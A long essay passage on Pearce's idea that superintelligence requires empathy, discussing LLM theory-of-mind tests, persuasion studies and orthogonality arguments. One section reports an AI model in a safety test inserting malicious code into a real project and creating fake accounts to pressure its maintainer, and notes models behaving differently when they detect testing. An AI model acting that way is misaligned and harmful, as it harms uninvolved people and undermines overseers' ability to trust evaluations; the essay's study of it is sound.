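Pearce could fairly reply that long chains test memory more than insight. People lose track of who believes what because their memories are short, and a computer's needn't be. But this reply would weaken his position, because it makes part of his third criterion a special case of the sixth, which he always expected machines to meet.

### Hints, irony and horrible curtains

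In *Testing Theory of Mind in Large Language Models and Humans* (2024), Strachan and colleagues compared GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Meta's Llama 2 with 1,907 people on a wider range of tests: false beliefs, irony, hints, misleading remarks and faux pas. GPT-4 did as well as people or better on everything except faux pas. Cristina Becchio, one of the researchers, said in an article reposted by Lifeboat that "we were all convinced" the models would fail.

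In a typical faux pas story, a woman visits a friend's new home and calls the curtains horrible, not knowing that the friend has just bought them. GPT-4 correctly identified that the friend would be hurt. But when the researchers asked whether the visitor knew the curtains were new, it tended to answer that the story didn't include this information. When they asked instead whether she was more likely to have known or not, GPT-4 answered correctly, so it had made the inference but had not committed to it in its earlier answer.

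Llama 2 had the opposite problem. It seemed to beat people at recognizing faux pas, until further tests showed that it was biased towards answering that the speaker didn't know. A model's score can therefore understate or overstate its ability, so judging whether machines can read minds requires looking at their wrong answers as well as their totals.

### Are the models just matching patterns?

Sceptics suspect that models recognise the type of story and supply the usual answer. Tomer Ullman tested this in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023) by making small changes that reversed the right answer. In one, the bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" was transparent, so anyone looking at it could see the popcorn. GPT-3.5, which had passed the ordinary version, still answered that the character expected chocolate.

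*Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* (Shapira and colleagues, 2024) found that language models had some ability to reason about minds, but that it was far from robust. The title raises the worry that the models resemble Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin who seemed to do arithmetic by tapping his hoof but was really watching the people around him for tiny movements that told him when to stop. The comparison is kinder to the models than it sounds, because Hans could read people even though he couldn't add.

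Smaller changes in wording also matter. Rivière and Jones (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, followed two families of open models through their training. The models succeeded on false-belief stories only fairly late in training, and only if they were large enough and trained on enough text. But a verb like "thinks" made them more likely to attribute a false belief to a character, even one who had seen everything. They may have learned this from ordinary English, where "she thinks it's in the basket" often implies that it isn't.

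An experiment on the inside of a model counts against the idea that nothing but surface matching is going on. In *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2026), Prakash and colleagues gave a version of Llama simple stories in which two characters each change the state of an object, sometimes without seeing what the other does. They altered the model's internal activity at chosen points and watched how its answers changed. It turned out to work roughly as follows:

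1. The model gives each character, object and state a kind of serial number, and stores the numbers that belong together in one place.
2. If the story mentions that one character can see the other, the model uses a further marker to copy what the second character did into its record of what the first believes.
3. When a question arrives about somebody's belief, the model looks up the matching numbers and retrieves the state that goes with them.

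This method keeps different people's beliefs separate, which involves more than recognising a familiar story, but it is completely unlike sharing a feeling. The stories were also very simple, and a mechanism that works for stories about bottles and cups may not work for one about a jealous sister.

Riemer and colleagues make a more serious complaint in *Position: Theory of Mind Benchmarks Are Broken for Large Language Models* (2025). A model may correctly predict what its partner in a game will do and then fail to choose the move that takes advantage of it. They call making the prediction literal theory of mind and acting well on it functional theory of mind. The paperclip maximizer would need functional theory of mind, because correctly forecasting a strike doesn't help it make paperclips unless it uses the forecast. *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (2026) also tests models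 by their behaviour, and reports selective deficits in how they represent their own minds. Pearce would welcome that result, since he thinks a computer has no insight into itself.

The results on altered items rule out the strongest claims for older models, but not mind-reading altogether. Kosinski counted a story as solved only if GPT-4 also got its altered versions right, and GPT-4 solved three quarters of the stories. GPT-4 is also several generations behind the models of late 2026.

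### Feelings and votes

Most of these tests concern beliefs, but Pearce cares more about feelings. *Large Language Models Are Proficient in Solving and Creating Emotional Intelligence Tests* (Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro, 2025) reports that six models averaged 81% on five tests that psychologists use on people, while the people in the original studies averaged 56%. One question asks what a man should do when a colleague steals his idea and is praised for it. The right answer is to talk to his boss, and one wrong answer is to steal an idea back. When ChatGPT wrote new questions, volunteers found them about as hard as the originals.

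That's a large gap, but the tests measure knowledge of what people typically feel and what usually helps, which millions of advice columns discuss. Knowing what a particular person feels is harder. The experiment in which synaesthetes watched speakers tell upsetting stories had a better measure, because the speakers had rated their own emotions. If models guessed those ratings more accurately than viewers who felt some of the distress themselves, that would be much stronger evidence against Pearce than a good multiple-choice score.

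Persuasion is closer to the cunning that Pearce had in mind. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) took part in a study of it by Hackenburg and colleagues, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in *Science* in December 2025. Nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with one of 19 models. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and changing its instructions made it up to 27% more persuasive. The most persuasive models filled their messages with factual claims, and more of those claims were false.

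Telling a model about the person it was talking to made much less difference. Success at persuasion is therefore weak evidence of mind-reading, because the models were not relying on insight into the people they persuaded. The result is also awkward for Pearce, who had argued that a machine without insight into people would be at their mercy. If many plausible facts can change people's minds, a machine may not need much insight into them to achieve its goals.

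### Two ways to read a mind

Philosophers have long disagreed about how people understand each other, and the disagreement helps to explain why a machine might understand people without feeling anything. According to simulation theory, you predict what someone will do by imagining yourself in their place and seeing what you would feel and decide. According to theory-theory, you predict it from general knowledge about how beliefs, desires and emotions lead to action.

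Pearce describes mind-reading as "an ability to simulate the perspective of other unitary minds", which puts him close to simulation theory. Theory-theory instead explains mind-reading as the use of rules about how minds work. Rusu (2026), in *Is phenomenal consciousness necessary for mindreading*, notes that this view would seem to allow even a philosophical zombie, an imaginary being physically like us but without experience, to have a theory of mind. The rules need only be good enough, and using them doesn't require feeling anything.

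In Nonzero's *Transcript of "A Chat with ChatGPT-4"*, the journalist Robert Wright points out that people, too, have only speech, facial expressions and other observable evidence when they judge what others are thinking. Pearce would answer that a person, unlike a machine, can compare that evidence with their own experience. That is a difference in method, but it would matter for prediction only if the machine's method gave worse results.

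Pearce has a better reply. Language models learned from text written by people with feelings, so their skill might be second-hand, like that of a deaf editor who can improve a concert review because so many hearing people have described concerts. If no one had ever felt grief, there would be no novels about it for a model to learn from. This may well be right, in which case mind-reading depends on someone having had feelings in the past. But that wouldn't help anyone outwit the machine, because it already has the text those people wrote.

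### Perelman and the importance of a theorem

Computers have gone much further on the sixth criterion than Pearce had reason to expect in 2012. In October 2026, OpenAI published a proof by its models of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, in *Working with Academic Communities to Build Scientific Understanding*. The result also settles two other central conjectures in analysis.

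Pearce had used Perelman to illustrate his fourth criterion, a sense of what is important. By that example, the machines now belong with Perelman rather than with the calendar savants. Human mathematicians chose the machines' problems and decided that they mattered, but Perelman also worked on a problem posed by someone else, Henri Poincaré, in 1904. Finding a long proof also requires judging which of countless possible steps are worth pursuing, which is at least a working sense of what matters for the task.

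Pearce himself no longer seems to treat a great theorem as the line between insight and savantism. In posts on his website, HedWeb (2026), he calls Isaac Newton "a prime example of autistic savantism", citing the thirty years Newton spent trying to turn metal into gold. If Newton was a savant, then savants can produce great theorems. The fourth criterion is left with only the claim that nothing matters *to* a machine that feels nothing, which no mathematical proof could support or refute.

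### Knowing that the target is real

A model can also have the right answer about other people without acting on it. In July 2026, AISI tested the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and the usual safeguards off. In 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it tried to slip malicious code into a real software project and set up fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. No harm resulted.

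In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, AISI (2026) replayed the scenario in a simulation. Telling the model that its target was a real person with no part in the test did not make it attack less often. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, the technical report on the same work, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it answered that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies.

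The model's written reasoning often concluded, on bad grounds, that the people involved were part of the simulation, so this isn't a clear case of knowing and not caring. The model may have had a false belief about its targets, and being told the truth might not have corrected it. But that ignorance would be strange, since the model could answer correctly whenever it was asked. The psychopathic offenders who could empathise on request, but mostly didn't, present a similar puzzle.

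Even if the model understood only the word "harm" and not harm itself, as Pearce could argue, it understood enough to see that a software maintainer might give in to pressure from several apparent strangers, and it set about creating them. Pearce's 2012 chapter had predicted that a rogue machine would fall victim to the low cunning of apes, but in this case the machine tried to manipulate a human.

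Correcting this behavior doesn't seem to require feeling either. AISI found that newer Claude models attacked less often, and Anthropic presumably didn't achieve this by making them feel pain. The newer models also mentioned more often that they were being tested, so some of the improvement might not carry over to real use.

### Pearce on zombies that talk

By March 2023, Pearce was asking ChatGPT questions. In *ChatGPT on The Biointelligence Explosion* (2023), he asks how full-spectrum superintelligences will differ from "generative AI chatbot zombies". Part of ChatGPT's answer was that such zombies are typically limited to a specific domain. That claim has become less accurate, and Pearce doesn't rely on it.

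In the slides for his 2024 talk, Pearce attributes the difference to architecture. He calls classical computers "idiots savants" whose ignorance of sentience is "architecturally hardwired". In his view, more data or a larger model wouldn't help, because no classical computer can solve the binding problem.

A year later, Pearce rated the abilities of such machines much more highly. In HedWeb's *Social Media Unsorted Postings* (2025), he writes that he would trust Grok or ChatGPT on most subjects over more than 99.99% of humans, and that if language models were human, we would call them "the greatest polymaths of all time". A polymath is more or less the opposite of a savant, so he can hold both views only because the meaning of "savant" has changed. It has gone from someone brilliant at one thing and poor at most others to something that may be brilliant at nearly everything except having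 experiences.

In the 2026 posts, Pearce admits he was "completely blindsided" by transformers, the design behind today's language models. In 2012 he thought a computer had no self to examine, but he now says later versions of Claude may develop the unfeeling counterpart of introspection to a richer degree than self-reflective humans. He cites chess as the reason he is now "very cautious about making claims about the upper bounds to zombie intelligence". People whose brains bind their experience normally will beat someone who can see only one object at a time, but the chess program Stockfish beats everyone.

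Stockfish is a good answer to a challenge that Pearce had set the year before. He argued that people who fear AI must make a convincing case for epiphenomenalism, the view that experience is a by-product with no effects of its own. If experience does have effects, he thought, a machine without it must lack something that general intelligence needs. But people who fear AI don't have to show that experience does nothing in humans. Aeroplanes fly without feathers, even though feathers help birds fly. Similarly, a human chess player may see the whole board through experience, while Stockfish finds a better move by other means. A machine without experience could still be dangerous if it had other means of doing the things that would make it so, and such means now seem to exist for predicting and influencing people.

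If Pearce is right that language models feel nothing, their test results refute the idea that social prediction needs feeling, at least for the kinds of prediction researchers have tested. Those results don't show that a model could run a long deception among people who know each other well and are watching for it, which is closer to the "open-field" setting Pearce specified.

The results have no bearing on Pearce's other claim, that one has to feel pain to know what pain is like. A model that answers every question about grief correctly may still, like Mary in her black-and-white room, not know what the experience is like, and no test of its answers could detect this. Pearce still holds that full-spectrum superintelligence requires "superhuman mentalising prowess", which he now describes as a rich empathetic understanding of all sentient beings, in a sense of "empathetic" that a score can't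 measure.

Pearce is less sure that the missing knowledge is useful. In the 2026 posts, he writes that anyone who understood suicidal despair or cluster headaches in more than a detached, abstract way would go insane, so only people who don't fully grasp suffering can study it at length. He admits, "Even now, I don't really understand what I'm nominally writing about." He wants AI to do as much of the work of ending suffering as possible, because it won't become discouraged.

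## Later versions of the distinction between optimising and understanding

*Empathetic Super-Intelligence*, a 2016 post on the blog Qualia Computing, opens with Pearce answering a question about empathy and superintelligence from the blog's author, Andrés Gómez Emilsson. Pearce says that a being that doesn't know there are other subjects of experience is fundamentally ignorant, and that "by definition a super-intelligence is not ignorant". Gómez Emilsson shares much of Pearce's outlook, but in the same post he describes a machine that is ignorant in this way and could still take over the world.

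Gómez Emilsson's machine designs nanotechnology (machinery built on the scale of molecules) but has no idea that minds exist. It predicts people with a statistical model of their past behaviour, which only has to be accurate enough for its plans. Yudkowsky's paperclip maximizer, by contrast, knows that it is making people unhappy. If Gómez Emilsson's machine were planning a factory in a city centre, it might learn that the moving objects there slow down its trucks between eight and nine in the morning and scatter when a siren sounds. It could use both facts without suspecting that anyone is trying to get to work.

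A model like this would probably do badly in unprecedented situations, such as a machine's attempt to take over the world. Pearce could reasonably make this point, but it matters less if the machine can do most of its work before people find out.

Gómez Emilsson thinks AI safety researchers mostly care about the ability to optimise, which he calls "fair enough" for safety purposes. He objects only when people treat that ability as the whole of intelligence. He would like "intelligence" to also include exploring, comparing and using very alien kinds of experience, partly for computation and partly for their beauty. This broader definition is compatible with everything Bostrom says about the dangers of AI.

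In 2019, in the comments under Pearce's passage on benevolence, Gómez Emilsson called the dangerous ability "causal power" and distinguished it from full-spectrum intelligence. He wrote that a partly conscious superintelligence could also have great causal power, and could even use new states of consciousness for its own purposes. Pearce's argument offers no protection from such a mind, because it has feelings but can't take every point of view. So a machine with feelings could still be a threat, and would become safe only when it reached the full-spectrum ideal, if at all.

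### A name for the dangerous part

Around the start of 2022, some effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good, had a similar argument online under a list of thirteen views about artificial general intelligence. The views ranged from wanting to build it as fast as possible to expecting it to kill everyone. One participant recommended Magnus Vinding's book *Reflections on Intelligence* as a reason to worry less. A critic replied that Vinding had written it before GPT-3, a 2020 language model that could write with apparent social skill although few people thought it was conscious. The critic added that human behaviour has a finite range, so a big enough table of responses could reproduce it.

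Nobody could build that table, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁴⁰⁰ possible hundred-word messages, far more than the 10¹²⁰ bits that Pearce gives as the limit for the accessible universe. The critic's better point was that a trained network might do the same job in much less space, and language models have since made that more plausible.

Vinding's defender answered that GPT-3's social skill came from people who did have feelings. The defender thought misleading all of humanity would be much harder, and doubted that any practical computer could do it without being conscious. The defender then quoted Pearce on mirror-touch synaesthesia. The critic granted that a full-spectrum superintelligence might well be good by default, but said Bostrom and Yudkowsky were worried about a blind process with no experience and no tendency to acquire any. The critic suggested calling this process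 "super-optimisation".

The defender still doubted that such a process could threaten humanity without people noticing and stopping it, since experience had evidently proved so useful in evolution. This is a weaker claim than Pearce's. Whether people notice in time depends partly on how closely they watch their machines and how fast the machines act. A machine could also be hard to stop whether or not it feels anything.

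The critic also wondered whether researchers should try to make a conscious machine on purpose, but found the methods alarming, mentioning experiments on miniature brains. *Introduction to Artificial Consciousness* (2025) raises the related concern that conscious machines could suffer in enormous numbers and, if their welfare mattered more than ours, might have a legitimate claim on resources that people need. Adding experience to a superintelligence could therefore create a new danger without removing the old one.

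Stuart Armstrong had suggested a similar change of vocabulary in *General Purpose Intelligence*, before Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out. He wrote that "efficiency" would be a better word than "intelligence" for what the orthogonality thesis is about. It sounds plausible that all rational beings would converge on the same morality, but ridiculous that all "superefficient algorithms would accomplish the same task". Pearce's claim also sounds less plausible in these terms, because few people would expect a superefficient algorithm to know what agony is like. But Pearce could fairly answer that Armstrong's word prejudges the matter too, since we don't expect a machine to know anything just because it is efficient.

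### Two kinds of intelligence in one argument

A choice of word does real damage if an argument needs it to mean two things at once. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, found this fault in the usual case for AI risk, which they reconstructed roughly as follows:

1. People may well build a superintelligent AI, and it would be out of their control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goal.
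3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk, meaning that it might wipe out humanity.

They think both premises are true, but of different kinds of intelligence. The first concerns general intelligence, which is the human kind and more of it, while the second concerns instrumental intelligence, or skill at finding means to a given end. If they are right, the conclusion doesn't follow.

Müller and Cannon then try using one meaning of "intelligence" in both premises. If both mean general intelligence, the second looks doubtful, because people can reflect on their goals and change them. Someone brought up to count grains of sand might eventually decide that it was a waste of time, and a superintelligence should be at least as capable of reconsidering its goals.

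If both premises are about instrumental intelligence, the first is doubtful. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than any human, has no information about the world outside the board. To threaten anyone, it would have to take into account facts outside the game, such as that it can't win if somebody turns it off. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who looks for ways to carry out his orders, with a general, who may give up a battle to win the war. They ask why a machine that could reason like the general about electricity and off switches could not also consider whether winning at Go matters.

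They imagine a much improved AlphaGo and list what it could and couldn't think if the standard argument were right. It could think of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent, but not that stabbing the opponent "hurts them, and should thus be avoided". The machine would need to know that stabbing hurts to predict what its opponent will do at the sight of a knife, so only the conclusion that it should therefore not stab anyone is in dispute.

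The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) replies in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* that being able to consider a claim doesn't mean accepting it. Greater intelligence makes it harder to believe that the moon is made of green cheese, because the claim is false. Müller and Cannon's list also includes the thought that killing all humans has negative utility. If "negative utility" means fewer wins at Go, and the killing wouldn't affect the number of wins, then the thought is false and an intelligent machine won't believe it. If it means more suffering and less pleasure in the world, the machine can recognise that the thought is true and still kill everyone, because its goal is to win at Go.

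So Häggström sees no need for a second kind of intelligence, because he treats ethical reasoning as one more ability that a machine can use for whatever goal it has. He describes a paperclip maximizer that reflects on its final goal and gives it up. A more powerful AI, whose goal is to preserve ecosystems, captures the maximizer and threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds, but promises to make 10¹⁷ paperclips and look after them if the maximizer adopts the same goal. The maximizer works out that accepting will lead to more paperclips, so it rewrites its goal. It shows the sort of flexibility that Müller and Cannon expect of a general intelligence, but only in order to increase the number of paperclips.

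Häggström admits that the reply would fail if there were objective moral truths, if any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them, and if knowing them compelled the agent to act on them. He doubts that all three hold, but he can't rule it out. He also concedes that his argument is slightly circular, because describing a machine with a stable paperclip goal already assumes that such goals are possible.

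Even if all three held, people might not survive, because the moral truth might call for turning them into "hedonium", Bostrom's word for what Pearce calls utilitronium. Häggström quotes Bostrom's proposed compromise, which is to convert almost all of the accessible universe but keep one galaxy, perhaps our own, for people and animals.

Some philosophers hold that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be wrong must be motivated not to do it. Dung (2024), in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, answers that this is a claim about what counts as a sincere judgement. If a machine said that killing is wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, these philosophers would conclude that it had never really judged killing to be wrong. "This is not comforting," Dung remarks, and it is no more comforting if Pearce is right that the machine never really understood agony.

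Dung also draws evidence from how engineers train AI. In reinforcement learning, they choose a reward and the system learns to collect as much of it as possible. The same methods work with very different rewards, including trivial ones, and some game-playing programs have learned to score points by going round in circles. Dung leaves open whether a machine could learn to handle a wide range of complex real-world tasks from any reward at all. If it couldn't, some goals might rule out some abilities. Pearce needs a connection of this kind between goals and abilities, but nobody has shown that the remaining goals would be kind.

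Müller and Cannon also asked for criticism on LessWrong, in a post called *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?*. One commenter thought a Go-playing machine could correctly answer quiz questions about consciousness and suffering and still care only about Go. The same commenter imagined a machine that destroys all life, fills the galaxies with computers and proves every possible theorem about Go before realising, perhaps thirty million years later, that Go doesn't matter. The commenter didn't expect this to happen. The scenario is still a problem for Pearce as well as for Müller and Cannon, because a machine that was bound to discover what pain is like might first kill everyone who could feel it.

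Some of Müller and Cannon's complaint still holds as a point about probability. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post by another critic, accuses people who worry about AI of a different switch, in which they defend the modest claim that an intelligent machine could have terrible goals and then proceed as if they had shown that this was likely. To estimate the probability of a catastrophe, one has to know how people will build and train their machines.

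### Reflection without feeling

For Müller and Cannon, general intelligence differs from instrumental intelligence because it can reflect on its goals, including on ethical grounds, but it doesn't have to feel anything. They quote Bostrom's remark that his definition of superintelligence is "noncommittal regarding qualia" and don't object to it, whereas Pearce does.

If a machine that felt nothing read every work of moral philosophy, decided that paperclips were not worth pursuing and stopped making them, it would be a good example of general intelligence in Müller and Cannon's sense, because it had evaluated its own goal. Pearce would still call it a zombie, because it has no experiences. A dog with a burnt paw knows what pain feels like, which Pearce thinks the machine does not, but the dog has presumably never asked whether its goals are worth having.

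Müller and Cannon's argument would cover machines without feelings, but it doesn't explain why a machine that concluded it should stop would want to. Pearce's explanation is that agony makes whoever feels it want it to end. This works only for a machine that can feel, so he can't reassure us about those without feelings.

The charge of using one word in two senses also applies to anyone who takes comfort from Pearce's definition. Suppose someone argues that every superintelligence understands suffering, that only a superintelligence could defeat humanity, and that humanity is therefore safe from machines that don't understand suffering. The first claim is true if "superintelligence" means what Pearce means by it. The second is plausible only if the word means something like causal power. Pearce warned about unfeeling machines in 2012, so he doesn't consistently make this mistake, but readers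 of his definition easily could.

The philosopher Steve Petersen's *Superintelligence as superethical* (2016) offers a different route from intelligence to ethics. Petersen argues that even "maximise paperclips" is too vague to program, because it leaves open whether staples count, or paperclips 20 nanometres long, or paperclips made when there is no paper left to clip. A machine would have to learn what its goal was, and he thinks it would do so by making all its beliefs and aims coherent. It would plan for its future copies and successors to share its goal, and it would recognise that its human designers had planned for it in the same way. Their purposes would then help to define its own, and it would aim for *useful* paperclips, which require people with paper. Since software is easy to copy, Petersen expects the line between the machine's goals and other people's to blur until it was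 reasoning about everyone's goals together, which is close to ethics. He gives this about a 30% chance of being right. If a goal is simple enough to specify exactly, such as making clips of a certain alloy and shape, he thinks "we would still be in serious trouble".

Pearce used the same doubts about lasting selves against Jane and her hamburger, but Petersen's machine reaches its conclusion without feeling anything. Petersen's argument is least convincing when it extends backwards to the machine's designers, since people who learn that evolution shaped them to have children still use contraception.

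### Restatements since 2025

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, denies that the orthogonality thesis applies to language models. Heylighen argues that because they learn from human writing, they absorb human values along with human knowledge, and those values help them pick out what is relevant. A machine that kept intelligence and values apart would, on this view, face a version of what philosophers call the frame problem. It would have far too many possible consequences to check and no way to tell which ones to ignore.

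Heylighen agrees with Pearce that language models don't feel, but his reason is that they don't have to keep themselves going, as living things do. A thirsty animal will travel a long way to find water, while a river that is drying up does nothing about it, and Heylighen thinks language models are like the river. They produce text for other people and take their goals from users, so in his view they have no drive to survive or dominate and nothing that could suffer. Pearce infers from this lack of feeling that the machine's intelligence is missing something, while Heylighen takes it as a reason not to fear that the machine will turn on us.

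That reassurance goes too far. A machine with no drives can still do harm while carrying out somebody else's task, as Mythos 5 did when it attacked a real software project during a test. Heylighen does say that the real challenge is getting models to apply the ethical values they have learned, and that incident is a good example. The frame problem also doesn't protect us from a machine that learned from people what is relevant, such as that shoppers care about price, and used this to make paperclips without any concern for the shoppers.

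*SciFi-Benchmark* (2025) presents data as evidence against the orthogonality thesis. It argues that machines acquire common sense as they approach general intelligence, which makes the paperclip scenario unlikely. For the project, a language model analysed why machines in science fiction make bad decisions. It attributed 14.8% of cases to misread instructions and only 0.5% to a lack of empathy, but these figures reflect novelists' choices and are not evidence of how real machines behave. Dung's objection applies here too, since a machine can identify the sensible answer and still pursue a different goal.

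*Architectural Wisdom* (2026) accepts the orthogonality thesis. It uses "intelligence" for the ability to pursue a goal and "wisdom" for the ability to judge whether the goal is worth pursuing. Pearce could likewise have invented a separate word for what he thinks machines lack. He would have had to give up the claim that an unfeeling machine can't be superintelligent, but he could have kept nearly everything he says about experience.

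*Why superintelligence is necessarily empathetic*, a post that AI company founder Aaron White submitted to LessWrong, cites Pearce but goes further than he does in claiming that empathy and intelligence are the same machinery. LessWrong automatically rejected the post under rules meant mainly to keep out writing and ideas produced with language models, so the rejection is not evidence about whether the argument works.

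White argues that predicting people in every situation requires simulating them in detail, including their suffering. White calls a machine incoherent if its model of the world treats suffering as an important cause of what people do but its decisions give suffering no weight. But suffering can be important as a cause without being important for its own sake. A paperclip maximizer that might face a strike, for example, would give suffering weight only according to its effect on output.

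White concedes much of this, noting that a chess grandmaster can model an opponent perfectly without helping them win. He then suggests several pressures that might lead a machine that understands people to help them. One is that suffering people resist and behave unpredictably, so a machine whose goal is a predictable world has a reason to let them flourish, although it would have at least as good a reason to sedate them. White concludes only that intelligence tends towards empathy. He accepts that a powerful optimiser without empathy is a real danger, though he won't call it superintelligent. He also takes no position on whether the machine would feel anything, which leaves out the most distinctive part of Pearce's idea.

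### How far the idea spread

Pearce's concept has had little visible influence on academic work about AI risk. Müller and Cannon list the *Singularity Hypotheses* volume in their references but not Pearce's chapter in it. Häggström, Petersen and Armstrong don't cite him, even though each discusses whether a superintelligence would have to be moral. Armstrong says the view that it would have to be is "surprisingly common" and names several people who have argued for something like it, but not Pearce. *Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually* (2016) cites Pearce's co-written overview of the volume, but that overview is mainly about the singularity in general.

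These are only a few papers, and others may cite Pearce, but most discussion of full-spectrum superintelligence by name has been on blogs and forums. One likely reason is that researchers who want to predict what a machine will do can leave open whether it feels anything, as Bostrom did. Philosophers who write about machine experience often treat it as separate from ability. As its title indicates, *On the independence between phenomenal consciousness and computational intelligence* (2022) argues for the opposite of Pearce's view.

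Some of the people involved knew Pearce's views. In his acknowledgements, Armstrong thanks shminux, the LessWrong commenter who had challenged Pearce with the example of the psychopath.
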